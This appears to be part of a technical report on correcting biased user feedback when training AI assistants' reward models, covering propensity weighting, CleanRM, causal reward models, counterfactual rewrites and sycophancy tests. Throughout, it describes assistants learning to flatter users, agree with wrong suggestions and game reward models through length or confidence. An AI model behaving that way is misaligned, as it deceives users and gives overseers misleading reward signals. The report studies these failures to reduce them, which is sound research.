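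### Why perfect propensities still favour flattery

Suppose a company somehow learns the true propensities. The approval formula shows what this would achieve:

$$P(\text{approval})=\theta\left[\epsilon^{+}c+\epsilon^{-}(1-c)\right].$$

The table compares a plain style with a flattering one, using invented values for each term.

| | Plain reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct, $c$ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
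| Propensity, $\theta$ | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Approval if correct, $\epsilon^{+}$ | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Approval if wrong, $\epsilon^{-}$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Approval rate in the log | 1.50% | 3.28% |
| After perfect IPS | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| After the affine correction | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The flattering reply gets more than twice as much approval in the log. IPS divides each rate by $\theta$, which removes the advantage that flattery gets from prompting more people to react. This makes the gap much smaller, but the flattering reply still scores higher because users approve of 70% of its wrong answers. As in search, reweighting by propensity cannot remove approval that people give by mistake.

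The affine correction also subtracts the mistaken approval:

$$\frac{P(\text{approval})/\theta-\epsilon^{-}}{\epsilon^{+}-\epsilon^{-}}.$$

For the flattering reply, this is $(0.82-0.7)/(0.9-0.7)=0.6$, the true value. The plain reply's score becomes 0.9, and the order is finally right.

However, the result depends heavily on the company's estimates. If it estimates $\epsilon^{-}$ for flattery as 0.5 instead of 0.7, the flattering reply's score rises to 0.8. If it ignores style and uses the plain reply's $\epsilon^{+}$ and $\epsilon^{-}$ for both replies, the score is 1.04, which is impossible for a probability and puts the flattering reply back in first place. The score is just as sensitive to the propensity $\theta$, falling to 0.14 if the company uses 0.045 instead of 0.04 and rising to 1.19 if it uses 0.035. The flattering reply's score is this sensitive because its $\epsilon^{+}$ and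 $\epsilon^{-}$ are close together.

### Reward models that correct for mistaken approval

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, apply the same correction to reward models under different names. They write $\mu$ for the chance that a good reply gets negative feedback and $\nu$ for the chance that a bad one gets positive feedback. If $r$ is 1 for positive feedback and 0 otherwise, the corrected value is

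$$\frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

If silence counts as negative feedback, then $\nu=\theta\epsilon^{-}$ and $\mu=1-\theta\epsilon^{+}$, and the correction is the same as the affine correction from search. Pan and colleagues state that noisy feedback alone generally can't determine the error rates $\mu$ and $\nu$ when they differ between replies. They therefore set aside 5% of the training data with clean labels. They train a network to predict both error rates for each reply so that the corrected feedback resembles the clean labels on similar replies. They then train the reward model on the remaining data, with those error rates built into its loss.

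The researchers compared CleanRM with more than 20 other methods, including their own earlier SelectiveRM, on the same three datasets Wang and colleagues used. The scores are again R², but they aren't comparable with ImplicitRM's because the simulated errors differed.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected feedback | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
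| CleanRM with one error rate for every reply | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM, which uses no clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Letting the error rates differ between replies improved the results considerably, and the worked example gives a reason to expect the same for flattery. But the experiments don't show that CleanRM would work on thumbs-up. Its sensitivity tests used error rates of up to 20%. In the worked example, 98.4% of correct plain replies get no thumbs-up, so $\mu$ is 0.984 and the correction divides by 0.01. One thumbs-up would count as 99.4, and its absence as −0.6. The "clean" labels in the experiments were ratings of helpfulness, overall quality and harm, so a company that wanted to favour correct replies would need labels for correctness instead.

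*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SelectiveRM, a method that needs no clean labels because it looks for labels that seem out of place. It compares the feedback on each reply with the model's scores for similar replies, then leaves out a chosen fraction of the data, the part that fits worst. This suits random slips, such as an annotator's lapse of attention. It seems less suited to flattery, because many users make the same mistake. If most users who react to a flattering wrong answer approve of it, the label that looks out of place comes from the user who noticed the error. The researchers acknowledge that their method may struggle when errors resemble a systematic pattern.

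Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM*, combine a correction for mistaken feedback with propensity weights, on the grounds that users mostly react to replies they feel strongly about. They report gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. Both are safety tests, so these results leave the question of correctness open too. (A different method, also called CausalRM, comes from *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* and targets shortcuts such as length and agreement with the user.)

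Other researchers have applied similar corrections at different stages of training. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the losses used with preference data, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) corrects yes-or-no rewards during reinforcement learning. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on interactions with real users, which avoids unrealistic simulated feedback. But real interactions don't come with the true answers that a simulation provides, so it is harder to check whether a correction has worked.

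### What a sample labelled for correctness adds

If experts check a sample of logged replies in each style, a company doesn't have to estimate $\theta$, $\epsilon^{+}$ and $\epsilon^{-}$ separately. The approval rate among wrong replies is $\theta\epsilon^{-}$, which is $\beta$ in the affine correction. The approval rate among correct replies is $\theta\epsilon^{+}$, and subtracting $\beta$ from it gives $\alpha$.

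In the worked example, users approve of 3.6% of correct flattering replies and 2.8% of wrong ones, so $\beta=0.028$ and $\alpha=0.008$. The corrected score is $(0.0328-0.028)/0.008=0.6$. The labelled sample doesn't separate $\theta$ from $\epsilon^{+}$ and $\epsilon^{-}$, but the correction needs only their combined effect.

But measuring a difference of 0.8 percentage points takes many labels. A company that labelled randomly chosen replies would need about 15,500 correct ones and 15,500 wrong ones to estimate $\alpha$ for the flattering style with a standard error of 0.002, a quarter of $\alpha$'s value. Most of these replies would have no user reaction.

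Labelling a sample of approved replies and a separate random sample of all replies would take less work. In the example, 34% of approved flattering replies are wrong, compared with 40% of all flattering replies. Multiplying the overall approval rate by the ratio of these two percentages gives $\beta$, which is $3.28\%\times0.34/0.40$, or about 2.8%. Roughly 2,100 labels in each sample would give the same precision. That is still a lot of expert time for one style, and a product has many styles and subjects.

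The random sample already shows that 60% of flattering replies are correct, so correcting the approvals is worthwhile only if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also hold for replies that nobody has labelled. For example, labels on cooking answers can help a company interpret reactions to tax answers if users treat flattering answers on both topics in much the same way, but the correction will be wrong for tax if people are better at spotting mistakes about cooking.

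Even with the right $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each reaction carries little information about correctness. To measure the difference in correctness between the plain and flattering styles with a standard error of 0.1, the company needs about 64,000 logged replies or 33 labelled replies in each style. One label therefore provides as much information as almost 2,000 logged replies, and ten million logged replies provide about as much as 5,000 labels. A small company would do better to put its effort into labels. A company with billions of logged replies might still learn something from them, but only if the errors in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small, because a larger log does not reduce those errors.

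A reward model trained only on the labels would avoid the bias in the reactions, but it might have too few examples to judge replies on unfamiliar subjects. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) studied a similar trade-off in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*. They wanted to compare AI models using logs in which users had chosen their own model. A user who likes short summaries, for example, may pick a model known for them and then rate it highly. The researchers combined a large log with a small experiment that assigned models at random, and with a simulator that reran each model on saved prompts.

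Under certain assumptions, the experiment and the simulator are provably enough to determine how good each model is, and the log can only make the estimates more precise. Using the experiment alone avoids the bias but gives noisy results when the experiment is small. None of the six methods tested was best in every case. The results depended on the amount of experimental data and on how closely the patterns in the log matched the outcome of interest.

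Correctness labels could serve the same purpose as the experimental data. One of the six methods trains a predictor on the log, then uses the experimental data to learn a correction to its predictions. A company could likewise train a model on user reactions, then use correctness labels to learn where approval and correctness differ. This would help most on subjects where users can tell good answers from bad ones. On other subjects, the reactions add little to the labels, and giving them too much weight would bring the bias back.

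### Is liking flattery an error or a preference?

Calling a thumbs-up on a flattering wrong answer "mistaken" assumes that the user wanted a correct answer. Search researchers are often wary of such assumptions. Vardasbi and colleagues see an advantage in clicks because they reflect what users actually prefer, which may differ from what annotators prefer on their behalf.

There is a good case for assistants respecting what users enjoy. Someone who is grieving or taking part in a role-play may want warmth much more than precision, and many conversations have no correct answer. A company that trains away everything its experts dislike imposes its own taste on adults who know what they enjoy. The people who missed GPT-4o's warmth after OpenAI replaced it had a real preference, and OpenAI later responded to it.

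CleanRM's main illustration shows how easily a preference can be labelled "noise". Pan and colleagues describe two reasonable replies, one offering practical help and the other empathy. They say that neither quality is always more important, but they also treat a vote for the empathetic reply as an error if the "true preference" favours practical help. Someone has to decide what the true preference is, because it can't be determined mathematically.

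One reason to treat approval of flattery as an error is that it often depends on a false belief. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a wrong answer about a medicine's dose presumably wanted the right dose and would take the thumbs-up back on learning the truth. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments who called sycophantic models objective or fair apparently thought they were getting an impartial opinion, so their ratings don't show that they would choose flattery over honesty. Flattery can also harm other people, since participants who got sycophantic replies were less willing to repair relationships with people they were in conflict with.

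One way to tell whether a user's approval reflects a real preference or an error is to ask whether they would still approve after learning what was wrong with the reply. Users would usually still like a friendly tone, but they usually would not still approve of a false answer to a factual question. The test is much harder to apply to personal advice, where people may disagree about what was wrong and some users might knowingly choose agreement. The argument for treating approval as an error seems stronger on factual questions.

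The affine correction can serve either view, because it estimates $c$, which is whatever the people labelling the replies judged. That could be accuracy, or whether an informed user would still approve. The correction doesn't penalise warmth itself. A flattering reply with a 90% chance of being correct would get the same score as a plain reply that is equally likely to be correct, and a company that wants to reward a friendly tone could do so separately.

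### Why corrections from old logs stop working

In search, a new ranker changes which document comes first, but people still look at the first position, so engineers can reuse propensities from old logs for some time. Training an assistant, however, changes the style of its replies, and $\theta$, $\epsilon^{+}$ and $\epsilon^{-}$ all depend on style, so estimates from old logs may no longer hold.

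Meta's experiment with hearts shows how a propensity estimate can stop applying after training. The old goodbyes mostly came at the end of conversations, but the trained assistant added goodbyes with the same wording in the middle. A propensity estimated from the old ones would not have applied to these.

The error can make a worse assistant look better. Suppose training makes the flattering style more persuasive, so that users approve of 85% of its wrong answers instead of 70%, while the share of correct answers falls from 60% to 40%. The approval rate rises from 3.28% to 3.48%. With the old values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the estimated correctness is $(0.0348-0.028)/0.008=0.85$. The company would think correctness had risen from 60% to 85% when it had fallen to 40%.

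The error can also go the other way. If users get tired of praise and $\theta$ falls from 0.04 to 0.03, with everything else unchanged, the same correction returns −0.43. The next round of training would then penalise the flattering style far more than it should, even when the answer is right.

Training also favours styles whose correctness the correction overestimates. Suppose the assistant can use 20 styles that are all correct 70% of the time, and the estimate of each style's correctness has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 89% on average. Training will favour the style with that estimate, so the corrected reward will rise even though the replies are no more likely to be correct.

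A style that goes beyond anything in the old logs is harder still, because the company has no reactions or labels for estimating its $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Jin and Syrgkanis' proof likewise covers only the kinds of output that appeared in the experiment. They also exclude conversations with several rounds, where the user's earlier messages can influence the reply in ways the saved prompt doesn't capture.

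Companies can watch for such changes, but they may not be able to detect them from reactions alone. Morandi and Viswanathan propose updating their estimates when the mix of topics shifts, when new topics appear or when the feedback on a topic changes. They haven't yet tested these rules on real traffic. In the example where correctness falls to 40%, the topics could stay the same while the approval rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement. Checking the correctness of a new sample after each release would detect the fall. For a product like Cursor's coding agent, which can get a new version every five hours, that would mean labelling replies almost continuously.

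## What can reduce the biases that propensity correction leaves?

Even with perfect propensities, a company's log doesn't show which approved replies were wrong. The remedies below all add information from outside the log.

| Remedy | Outside information it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training on pairs that differ in one feature | A decision about which features shouldn't count, and faithful rewrites | Real flattery is harder to isolate than a stock phrase |
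| Separating a feature from quality inside the reward model | A way to measure the feature | The feature may sometimes deserve credit |
| Rewriting replies at random in a live product | Live users and faithful rewrites | Rewriting can change tone but not the verdict |
| Asking for ratings later | Users who have found out what happened | Some errors never come to light |
| Automatic checks | An answer key, a software test or a tool's log | Many questions have none of these |
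| Limiting the weight of user reactions | A separate measure of quality | That measure may be biased too |
| Sycophancy tests before release | Questions with known answers | A model can pass and still flatter some users |
| Learning from what users write back | Users who notice errors and describe them | Users can be wrong |

### Training on pairs that differ in one feature

A reward model is unlikely to learn that praise is irrelevant unless its training data includes the same reply with and without praise. Researchers can create such pairs by having a language model rewrite existing replies.

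Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, instead of comparing a rewrite with the original, cancels out changes that come from rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four public reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average.

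To correct the models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither reply had the feature, rewrote the losing reply to exaggerate the feature, and trained the models to keep preferring the original winner. Average disagreement fell to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

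The rise for sycophancy isn't necessarily a failure. The reward models already chose the flattering version less often than people did, and training made them choose it even less. The benchmark was raters' preferences, so the result doesn't show whether the models got better or worse at recognising correct replies. With only 100 questions, a change of 3.8 points could also be due to chance.

However, these training pairs may teach the model that flattery is a sign of a bad reply, because GPT-4o added flattery only to replies that were already worse than the winning ones. To learn that flattery is irrelevant, the model would also need pairs in which a flattering reply wins because its content is better.

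*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* uses a more balanced design for length, in which some pairs have similar content but different lengths and others have different content but similar lengths. The paper reports less length bias in the reward model and more concise replies from the assistant trained with it.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the qualities a reply should have, because it is difficult to list every unwanted feature in advance. A language model lists qualities such as factual accuracy, then rewrites replies to make them better or worse in one of those qualities. The researchers also pair existing answers under an unrelated question and label them as ties. For example, two answers about cooking are equally unhelpful under a question about tax, so the reward model should learn not to favour the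 longer or better formatted one. The method improved average accuracy by up to 5.4% on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models choose the better of two replies.

This method depends on the language model knowing what makes an answer good, but making an answer worse is easier than judging whether it was right. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model insert small errors into replies, for example by reversing cause and effect. Human reviewers confirmed that the errors had made 92% of the sampled technical replies worse, but only 59% of the sampled creative writing. A company could use the same technique to pair a plain correct reply with a flattering wrong one, at least on technical subjects.

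### Tests that use a stock phrase as flattery

Some newer reward models are designed to learn which features are irrelevant without people specifying them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the model's internal representation of a reply into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the representation is adjusted to make those predictions fail. This is meant to move features that don't affect quality into the unused part.

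To test this method against sycophancy, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred replies and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. An ordinary reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while the new model lost 1.7 points.

However, the phrase neither flatters the user nor agrees with anything. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) and *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) use "Yes, you are right." instead. This phrase is closer to sycophancy, but it is still fixed text that researchers inserted into existing replies. Real agreement can affect the whole reply, including which facts it mentions and what it advises.

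Splitting the representation may also fail on engagement signals, because the training objective rewards whatever predicts people's choices and includes no separate information about why they made them. If users reliably approve of flattery, flattery predicts approval, so the second network pushes it out of the part that the reward ignores. The model may then keep it in the part that sets the reward.

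### Separating length from quality, and what can go wrong

A simpler approach is to choose a feature, such as length, and remove its effect on the reward. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates how a trained reward model's scores vary with length and subtracts that trend. This takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 replies. Because the effect of length may not be linear, Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025) train a small extra model to learn it in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*.

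Correcting for length can do harm because some questions need long answers. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested ODIN, an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality and uses only the quality score. ODIN almost eliminated the correlation between length and reward, but the model's agreement with human preferences fell from 62% to 58%. On pairs where length mattered to people, the model's failure rate rose from 19% to 45%. Some increase was almost automatic because the researchers sorted the pairs by the lengths of the chosen and rejected replies, so the fall in overall agreement is better evidence of harm.

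Their alternative keeps the length score but lets its weight depend on the question:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+w(x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

Here $q$ is the quality score, $\ell$ is the length score and $w(x)$ is a weight that the model predicts from the prompt $x$. Agreement with human preferences rose to 63%. GPT-4o preferred an assistant trained with this reward to one trained with the ordinary reward in 37% of comparisons, and preferred the other in 28%. But the model learns the weight from the same preferences that contain the bias. If people approve of padding on medical questions, the model will learn to reward long answers to them.

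Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove features from inside the reward model. They average the model's internal activations for replies with a feature and for replies without it, and treat the difference as the feature's direction $p$, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from every new reply's activations $h$:

$$h' = h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

The correction worked fairly well for hedging. Before it was applied, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. The correction reduced both biases. Afterwards, the models still preferred plain answers on questions they could answer but preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong. This distinction matters because rewarding every hedge would only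 replace one bias with another.

Agreement with the user was much harder to remove. The researchers took questions that each reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. The models seem to represent agreeing with a correct user in much the same way as agreeing with a mistaken one.

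### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. If $n$ is the number of tokens in a reply, the reward was

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n}{100}.$$

With $\lambda=8$, a reply that is 100 tokens longer has to score 8 points higher to offset the length penalty. The researchers compared this setting with $\lambda=4$ and with no penalty, running each version four times.

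| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected training from length to confidence. This is plausible because hedges add words and reward models tend to give them lower scores. But stated confidence rose only slightly while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, so confidence may not be the whole explanation. Shorter replies may also leave the model less room to work towards an answer.

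A length penalty could also favour agreement. In 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts whose posters were in the wrong, the researchers found that replies endorsing the poster were about 125 characters shorter. In their own training runs, however, the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy.

They also proved that no test on a fixed set of replies can guarantee that a correction has worked. The same corrected reward model can improve one assistant and make another worse, because they start with different habits and training moves them towards different replies. The fixed test gives the reward model the same score in both cases, even if the test includes the true quality of every reply.

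When Lamparth and colleagues applied the 2024 calibration method to five reward models, the average correlation between length and reward across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares replies to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest models now penalised length on one set of prompts and favoured it on another. When the researchers used the corrected models to choose the best of several answers to maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points with one of the models.

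The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. They recommend training at least two different assistants with the corrected reward, or using that reward to select their replies, and then measuring the replies' length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

### Rewriting replies at random in a live product

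Search engines measure position bias by swapping results. An assistant could similarly write a reply, rewrite it in another style without changing the content, and show each user one of the two versions at random. A difference in reactions would then come from the style.

The test becomes more useful if experts also label a sample of the replies as right or wrong. Suppose 80% of replies are correct and users give thumbs-up at these rates:

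| | Plain version | Warm version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Wrong replies | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| All replies | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The overall rates show only that warmth attracts approval. The labels show that a thumbs-up is weak evidence of correctness on a plain reply and no evidence on a warm one. The company could then ignore ratings of warm replies when training for correctness and still offer warmth to users who want it.

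A large company has enough traffic for this. Detecting the overall difference between 1.5% and 2.0% with 80% probability takes about 11,000 replies in each style. Detecting the same proportional increase in heart reactions, which appear on about 0.1% of Meta's messages, would take about 165,000 per style. These figures assume independent replies, so a test in which users rate several replies each would need more.

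The rewrites would need checking, because a model asked to add warmth may also drop a warning. A company could limit the risk by only removing existing praise, so that the experiment never makes a reply more flattering. Removing hedges needs more care, since "I'm not sure" may accurately describe how uncertain the answer is.

A more basic limit is that random rewriting can measure the influence of tone, length and layout, but not of agreement with what the user did, because changing "you were right to leave" to "you were wrong to leave" changes the content. That kind of agreement may do the most harm. In the experiments on personal conflicts, the verdict had a large effect on ratings, while warmth had no significant effect.

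No company appears to have published a test that randomly varies the style of an assistant's replies to real users, keeps the content the same, and records users' reactions. In Meta's live experiment, Han and colleagues varied how much weight training gave to predicted heart reactions, which changed both the content and the style of replies. Yazan and colleagues randomised warm and neutral versions of the same answers, but they used paid participants and did not record reactions. Google's A/B tests of bold titles changed search results, not assistant replies.

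### Asking for the rating later

A user who gets a recipe, a piece of code or advice about a refund will often learn within days whether it worked. Asking for a rating then would make users less likely to approve of wrong replies.

In the earlier example, users who were ready to react approved of 90% of correct flattering replies and 70% of wrong ones. Suppose that after a week, 60% of the people who got a wrong answer have discovered the error and no longer approve. Approval of wrong replies falls to 28%, so the gap in approval between correct and wrong replies grows from 20 percentage points to 62. If the company knew these rates, it could learn as much about correctness from the later ratings even if only about a sixth as many people answered.

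People who had a bad experience may be more likely to answer a request for a delayed rating, or may have stopped using the product. Measuring behaviour can avoid some of this problem because it doesn't require anyone to answer a question. For example, Cursor measures how many of its agent's edits stay in users' code, which is a kind of delayed rating. Edits that stay aren't necessarily correct, though, since they may contain hidden bugs.

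Delaying the rating helps only if the user learns in the meantime whether the assistant was right. Someone whose chatbot took their side in a quarrel may feel just as justified a month later, especially if they never tried to make up. Return visits are a poor substitute for a delayed rating, because people can return for the flattery. The company has to ask about the outcome, such as whether the refund arrived, rather than whether the user is still happy with the assistant.

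### Automatic checks of correctness

When a program can check the answer, the company doesn't need to infer correctness from users' reactions. A program can compare maths answers with an answer key and run tests on software. Some everyday tasks also leave a record. In the simulation of failed bookings, for example, the booking tool's output showed the error that users couldn't see.

Such checks can also reveal when a learned reward has stopped tracking quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* compares the predicted reward with true accuracy during training on maths. With InfoRM, one of the competing reward models, accuracy on a set of difficult problems fell from 53.3% before training to 24.9% afterwards. The paper describes a sharp divergence between the reward and the true score, so the training would have looked successful if judged by the reward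 alone.

A check can miss problems it doesn't test for, so a program can pass its tests and still do something the user didn't want. Most questions about health, law or relationships have no reference answer to check against. Companies may use another language model as the checker, but it can miss the same errors as the assistant and can rate a polished reply above a correct one.

### Limits on the weight of user reactions

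A company can also cap how much user reactions affect the total reward. Suppose they can never move one reply more than 0.2 points ahead of another. A flattering reply then can't beat a frank one that the quality reward scores 0.3 points higher. The cap limits how much quality each choice can sacrifice, but it doesn't limit how flattering the assistant eventually becomes, because user reactions still decide every choice between equally good replies.

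Meta's reward weights instead determined how much training each reward received, because Han and colleagues gave each reward its own set of prompts. The helpfulness reward didn't score replies to the prompts assigned to the hearts reward, and the main restraint on those replies was the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If all the rewards scored the same reply, a low score for accuracy could cancel out a high one for warmth.

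Han and colleagues also propose using the predicted rate of heart reactions to block releases that users would like less. They say it should be only one check alongside others for helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because on its own it would give too much weight to positive tone. The check could still prevent a company from correcting sycophancy, because a less flattering version would probably get fewer hearts and fail, even if its answers were better.

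All these limits rely on another measure of quality. If that measure comes from raters who miss errors in confident replies, giving hearts less weight won't remove the raters' bias.

### Sycophancy tests before release

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy after withdrawing its GPT-4o update. The test that Fein and colleagues used on reward models would also suit an assistant. Testers first find questions the assistant answers correctly, then repeat those questions with a wrong suggestion from the user and count how often the answer changes. The first step lets testers tell whether a wrong answer comes from deferring to the user or from not knowing the answer.

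The test should also include correct suggestions, because an assistant could get a perfect score on wrong suggestions by always disagreeing. In Fein and colleagues' study, the reward model least likely to follow wrong suggestions followed them 24% of the time and accepted 96% of correct ones.

Factual questions can test for only some kinds of sycophancy. An assistant might stick to a correct answer about geography when a user disagrees, yet still endorse a user's plan to stop taking medicine. Testers also need to vary the user, because the simulated assistant that encouraged harmful behaviour in 2% of users did no worse than the original on standard sycophancy tests. They need to test long conversations separately, because harmful patterns can develop gradually.

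### Are users' own words a better signal?

A thumbs-down shows that something was wrong, while a written complaint may show what. Researchers disagree about whether this extra information helps in training.

The most favourable result comes from *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), in which people played a game where they described abstract shapes to a model, which had to select the right ones from a set of ten. After each round of about 330 games, the researchers used the original version of the model to infer from the players' next messages whether each choice had been right, then trained the model on the choices that seemed to have gone well. Over six rounds, the share of games the model completed rose from 31% to 82%.

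The game determined success, so no judge could be swayed by style. But the players always knew which shapes were right, so their feedback was usually reliable, whereas people who ask an assistant for facts often don't know the right answer.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied ordinary conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. They found replies that users had complained about and used GPT-4o-mini to write new ones, either from the original question alone or from the question and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench.

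| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on short questions and hurt in all four on hard ones. Vicuna even scored below the 26.0 it had reached on WildBench before any of this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the question already gives precise instructions. The data was also noisy. When they tested their automatic method on complete conversations, only 61% of the messages it identified as feedback were feedback.

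Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the complaints are useful and that AI judges fail to recognise the improvement. They asked a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, to revise faulty replies with and without feedback. In their controlled test, they inserted the errors themselves, so they knew what a successful revision had to fix. The table shows the share of errors each model fixed.

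| Feedback the model received | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Feedback that said only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down provides, gave about a third of the benefit of full instructions. This is good evidence that words can contain more useful information than a button press. But the model that inserted the errors also wrote the feedback, so the simulated user's feedback was always based on exact knowledge of the errors.

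The researchers then used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Feedback raised the share of problems that the large model fixed from 70% to 89%, and the small model's from 26% to 53%. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the revisions with and without feedback. When only the revision with feedback had solved the problem, Gemini rated that revision higher just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The remaining cases include ties, so Gemini didn't rate the failed revision higher in all of them.

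The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it looks, because another AI judge decided whether each problem was fixed. This judge agreed well with human annotators in the controlled test, with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, so some of the apparent mistakes in the comparisons may be cases where the problem wasn't really fixed.

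The controlled test still supports the main argument. When only one revision succeeded, the judge preferred it in 81% of cases for the small model but 55% for the large one, whose remaining errors were harder to spot. Yet when the judge compared an original reply with a copy that differed only in the inserted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. So the judge could recognise the errors, but often missed them when the replies also differed in style and structure. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more, and the judge may have favoured them for that.

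This could explain part of Liu and colleagues' result, since GPT-4 scored their models and might have missed improvements on hard questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised individual replies. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test this. A revision helps the person who complained, whereas training affects everyone who asks something similar. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model that learned from this might give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out about half of the real complaints as too personal to apply to other users. Liu and colleagues didn't use such a filter.

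Learning from praise is riskier than learning from complaints. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

Training on complaints can also teach sycophancy. For real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted a problem as fixed if the new reply addressed the user's feedback. By that measure, giving in to a user who wrongly rejects a correct answer can count as a success. A company that trains on complaints therefore needs to check whether the user was right, which again requires information that the conversation may not contain.
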